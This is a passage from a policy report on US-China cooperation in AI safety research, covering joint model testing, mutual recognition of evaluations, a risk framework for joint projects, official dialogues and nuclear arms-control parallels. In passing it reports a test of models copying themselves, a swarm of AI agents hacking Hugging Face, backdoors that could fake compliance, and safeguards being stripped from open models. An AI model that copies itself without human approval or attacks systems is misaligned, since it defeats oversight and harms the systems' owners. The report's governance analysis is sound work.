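In the agent test, South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. France tried simpler grading instructions because the original ones required the grader to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

The institutes designed these exercises to improve their methods, so the results are a poor check on any company's claims. Vij and colleagues, for instance, name the two models they tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but don't say which got which score.

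Taxpayers cover most of the cost, which is mainly staff time. For the agent test, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and native speakers marked the results. For the chatbot test, Australia used researchers from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

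### Referees and replication programmes

Reading published referee reports is much cheaper than rerunning the experiments. Journals rarely pay referees, so the universities and companies that employ them bear the cost of the review. *Nature*'s referees got DeepSeek to add safety results to its R1 paper, but referees usually judge the manuscript and don't rerun the experiments.

The American researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 162, or 64%. When he asked authors for help, he succeeded 85% of the time if they replied and 4% if they didn't. Authors may be more willing to reply when their papers are sound, but the gap is so large that their help probably mattered too. A sound result may therefore look irreproducible if an American researcher hesitates to write to a Shanghai lab, or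 if the lab hesitates to reply.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge recruits students and other volunteers to retest recent conference papers. They signed up to check 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019. Their reports often confirm some of a paper's claims and not others, so the programme doesn't produce a simple success rate. Universities support much of the work by providing computers and teaching time.

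A programme to rerun the experiments in safety papers wouldn't have to be expensive. At two days per paper, one engineer could do this for a random hundred Chinese papers in roughly a year to see whether they deserve less trust. Papers that need large models would take longer, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

### China's proposal for mutual recognition

On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen proposed that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Foreign companies have some access to the standards group he chairs. Its 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

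Mutual recognition already exists for products such as electrical equipment. An approved laboratory in one country tests the product against an agreed standard, and authorities in another country accept the report without repeating the test. The manufacturer usually pays for the test and saves the cost of a second one. Governments or accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent.

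AI models are harder to certify because they keep changing after testing. AISI Japan's *活動報告書 概要版* (2026), a summary of work by Japan's AI safety institute, warns that conventional methods may not keep up. The last step in the institute's roadmap is still mutual recognition between countries.

Secrecy is another obstacle. NAAIMES points out that keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, but a foreign regulator would then have to accept results from a test it couldn't inspect. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. Researchers want better ways to do this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes secure evaluation infrastructure in its research agenda. Its contributors come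 from Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, UK AISI and Anthropic, among others.

In July 2026 more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States, discussed mutual recognition of standards at a closed meeting in Shanghai. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the computer scientist Andrew Yao told them that open methods and reproducible evaluations build trust. In a United Nations transcript, a co-chair of a session on AI governance also calls for steps towards recognising other countries' tests and audits.

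So far these are only statements of intent. A Chinese action plan in 2025 also supported joint testing, but AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* found no government body publicly named to carry it out. The American agency CAISI said in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which gives Chinese regulators a reason to examine its proposals carefully.

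CAICT and Singapore's institute could start without accepting each other's results. Each could test the same open model with the same prompts, publish its transcripts and grade the other's. If the scores differed, the transcripts would show whether the model had behaved differently or the graders had disagreed. The Mandarin prompts from the 2025 chatbot test are already public, so neither institute would need to translate anything.

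## Keeping scientific cooperation going between rivals

Joint projects carry risks that reading a foreign paper doesn't, because partners share drafts and failed attempts, and sometimes give each other access to their systems. A government may therefore object to a project even if the scientists are honest and the research is sound.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and 21 co-authors, offers a way to sort joint projects by risk. It looks at what the partners would be working on, whereas research-security rules depend mostly on who the partner is. Two of the co-authors have some stake in the answer because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists. None of the 22 lists an affiliation in China, so the framework probably reflects the US government's concerns better than the Chinese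 government's.

### How a safety project can do harm

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and also better at following instructions. A government that wants these gains for itself won't want its scientists to develop the method with a rival.

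A project can also help one side more than the other. This matters most to the country in the lead, because its partner may gain know-how or access to better equipment.

Other projects expose secrets that aren't about AI. Researchers need to know a country's digital infrastructure in detail, including its weak points, to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it. A partner may also act in bad faith, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

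Bucknall and colleagues considered these dangers in four areas of research. The table condenses their assessment.

| Area | Makes AI more powerful | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if checks cover only known claims | Possible, for instance during inspections | A backdoor could fake compliance |
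| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choice of topic | No access to systems, but states can bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, because most tools have many uses | Less likely, because both sides have the same tools | Possible if it builds on national systems | Tampering, or misuse of computing power |
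| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Only indirectly | Possible, through techniques for getting the most out of a model | Depends on the subject | Little for shared test sets, more for joint tests |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't advise against working on infrastructure or evaluations. They give no numbers or weights for these judgements, and another group could reasonably rank the areas differently.

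### A shared incident form and a joint cyberattack test

American and Chinese researchers could agree on what counts as an AI incident, and what a report of one should contain, without making any model more powerful or teaching either side a new technique. A blank report form would reveal no secrets, but a completed one might if it explained how an attacker got into a company's network, so the researchers would have to agree in advance on which details to leave out. The main opportunity for bad faith is in the definition of an incident. A government could push to include politically unwelcome answers, and the other side would need to notice and refuse.

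Now suppose the same researchers want to test how well their countries' best models carry out cyberattacks. A good test would give anyone who wants a more dangerous model a score to improve, even though measuring an ability doesn't itself increase it. Testers also use special instructions and tools to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and each side could reuse the other's. Even the instruction to "think step by step" once improved models' results considerably. Realistic targets would reveal how real networks are defended, and a partner with access to an unreleased model might copy or misuse it.

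The risk depends more on the subject of the research than on its type. A joint test of whether models give false or biased answers is also an evaluation, but it would raise few of these problems. A university deciding whether to approve a project would therefore learn more from a one-page description of the work than from the name of the research area.

### Why verification does well

An evaluator might try to discover which data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier checks the developer's claim that a particular dataset was used to train a particular model. A well-designed check reveals only whether the claim is true. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used, for example, would not improve the model.

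Verification still carries risks. Inspectors in a data centre would see which chips it has and how guards protect it, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Joint work also makes a verification tool more useful, because no government would rely on a device that its rival had designed alone. Protocols offer less because they mostly record what everyone already knows, which is also why they are safe to work on. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their analysis, so they rank the areas by risk, not by value. Verification is probably more worthwhile than protocols, but it is far from ready. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying the use of computing power as nascent.

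### The case against cooperation

Many people in Washington would reject the idea that choosing topics carefully makes cooperation with China safe. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the greatest risks from Chinese AI come from the political system behind it. Remler writes that the Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power, so "any company can function as an instrument of state power".

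Remler sees Chinese AI safety policy the same way. The rules require models to reflect socialist values and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. He considers this political control, not safety in the Western sense, and argues that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined in its diplomacy to hide this meaning. He also thinks Beijing promotes the United Nations as the main forum for AI because it can win over developing countries there and keep non-governmental organisations out.

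He also argues that Western researchers, by concentrating on American companies, have exaggerated the dangers of technology built under the rule of law and let Chinese developers escape scrutiny. None of his six recommendations involves working with Chinese scientists. They include publishing risk assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release, testing the models in a classified programme and meeting allies every month.

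Accusations of copying have added to the distrust. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. An opponent of cooperation can reasonably ask why companies that ignored the terms of a commercial service, perhaps with official knowledge, would respect the limits of a research partnership.

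Beijing is suspicious too, and objects to safety measures that might stop it from catching up. Four days after the accusation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in which he called for slowing AI development for safety and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that American talk of safety is a way to stay ahead.

### Replies to the case against

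Some former American officials share this distrust of Beijing but see it as a reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said in July that talks are how Washington finds out where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed.

Chu also said that without talks the United States couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials can read that remark, and presumably they make the same calculation about the United States. Her argument gives each side a good reason to attend talks, but also a reason to say as little as possible in them.

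The copying accusations, even if true, are a weak argument against joint safety research. Distillation requires only a large number of a model's answers, which a company can collect without meeting American scientists, so cancelling a workshop on verification wouldn't prevent it. The accusations do suggest that an agreement with these companies should include a way to check whether they keep it, which verification researchers are trying to provide.

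Remler's argument is also much stronger against cooperation in some areas than in others. It barely applies to an open-source verification tool, since anyone can inspect the code whatever the party's motives. It applies best to protocols, where a vague phrase about "safety" could give censorship international approval. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests. They cite Chinese actors who pushed standards through the United Nations telecoms agency and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse exceptional. Someone who takes Remler seriously might reverse part of their ranking and treat protocols as riskier than they look.

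Remler also insists on judging Chinese models by what they can already do, not by how far they trail American ones. If he is right that they can already contribute to serious cyberattacks, then Americans are safer when Chinese developers use better safeguards, including ones that Americans helped to design. The disagreement is then about whether Chinese companies would adopt those safeguards. They have a poor record of publishing safety tests, but they might still adopt a cheap method that worked.

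### Where the scientists meet

Most scientific contact between rivals takes place through joint reports and Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts who don't represent their governments.

| Channel | Participants from outside China | Participants from China | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Joint statements, including a list of red lines |
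| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Bengio as chair, with academics from many countries | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, among others | A survey of the evidence on AI risks |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT | A list of research priorities |
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University talks, since 2019 | American scholars and former officials | Tsinghua scholars and other Chinese experts | A glossary of AI terms |
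| Safety meetings at the World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2026 | Delegates from Britain and the United States | Yao, with Chinese institutes | Discussion of recognising each other's standards, but no agreement |

Some of these products have anticipated later research, though nearly all are documents and therefore easy to dismiss. In March 2024, participants at a meeting of the International Dialogues in Beijing agreed in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Nine months later, the Fudan team published its test of whether models could copy themselves and called the result a crossed "red line". The statement may not have inspired the experiment, since OpenAI and others were already testing for the same ability, but Chinese and Western scientists had by then agreed that the question mattered.

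Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The laboratory then used it in the risk assessment that Jack Clark publicised. Western and Chinese academics at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues in Venice also identified verification as a subject for joint work, as Bucknall and colleagues later did.

The same few people take part in several of these channels. Bengio chairs the international report, takes part in the International Dialogues and is one of Bucknall's co-authors. Sören Mindermann, another co-author, led the 2026 Singapore Consensus with Stephen Casper. Andrew Yao attends the International Dialogues and spoke at the closed meeting in Shanghai. People who have met for years can speak more frankly, which is probably why these channels have lasted. But several of the channels would weaken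 at once if a handful of scientists retired or stopped getting visas.

Companies are less involved than universities. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, but this was unusual enough to make news. Government support isn't guaranteed. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, collaborated on the first edition of the international report in 2024. According to *Time*, the US government declined to back the 2026 edition, though American researchers still contributed.

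### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, but gave no date or agenda.

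On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue, held as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI under trade officials brings it to people with real authority, but a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

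Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term. Disagreeing over a name is harmless in itself, but the two governments will also have to agree on what an "incident" is.

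Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese company, OpenAI would probably have known before the White House did, and the public agreement doesn't specify whether OpenAI would have to tell anyone. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the involvement of private companies was a missing element. By 17 November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

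The record of earlier hotlines isn't encouraging. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the channel because the two sides needn't trust each other first, only accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

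The most promising item for scientists came in a speech on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be as safe as comparing grading instructions or as sensitive as sharing ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

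When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did reach one agreement: according to Bessent, neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

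There appears to be no public account of a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, although both governments had promised one. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A professor in Berkeley cannot learn from any of these agreements whether it is safe to write a paper with someone at Tsinghua. A short public list of safety topics on which both governments welcome joint research would probably help scientists more than the incident channel. It would take little to produce and would reassure people who now avoid permitted work because the rules are vague.

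### Bomb locks and test sites

Supporters of cooperation often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. The best-known case is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

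The United States was less willing to help later. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. By then the locks were more sophisticated and engineers had built them deep into the weapons. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal but didn't share the locks. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same worry about backdoors in shared software.

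The history suggests that rivals can share a simple principle much more easily than a finished system. The Peking University method that penalises harmful answers during training is like the early locks, because researchers can explain it in a few pages of mathematics without revealing anything about any company's model. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons is more like the later locks, because its developers would have to describe the dangerous knowledge to explain exactly what it blocks.

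American and Soviet monitoring of each other's nuclear tests is a closer parallel to verification research. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured the force of an explosion at the other's site. The results helped bring a treaty limiting the size of underground tests into force in 1990. The scientists needed to measure the size of the explosions, and both governments took care to keep them from learning anything about how the bombs worked.

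The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 used the same principle. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with approved cameras and sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first. The treaty also shows how fragile such arrangements are, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Some safety methods make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the computers are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Governments owned all the warheads, while private companies build most of the advanced models. Anyone can also download an open model and remove its safeguards, as the Kimi K2.5 study showed, which has no equivalent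 for warheads.

The 1986 seismometer project may still be the best model for AI scientists, because private researchers produced useful data without waiting for a treaty between their governments, though they did need the Soviet government's permission. A university in each country could try something similar with a small training run that involves no secrets. Each would announce how much computing power it had used, and the other would try to confirm the figure without seeing the model.
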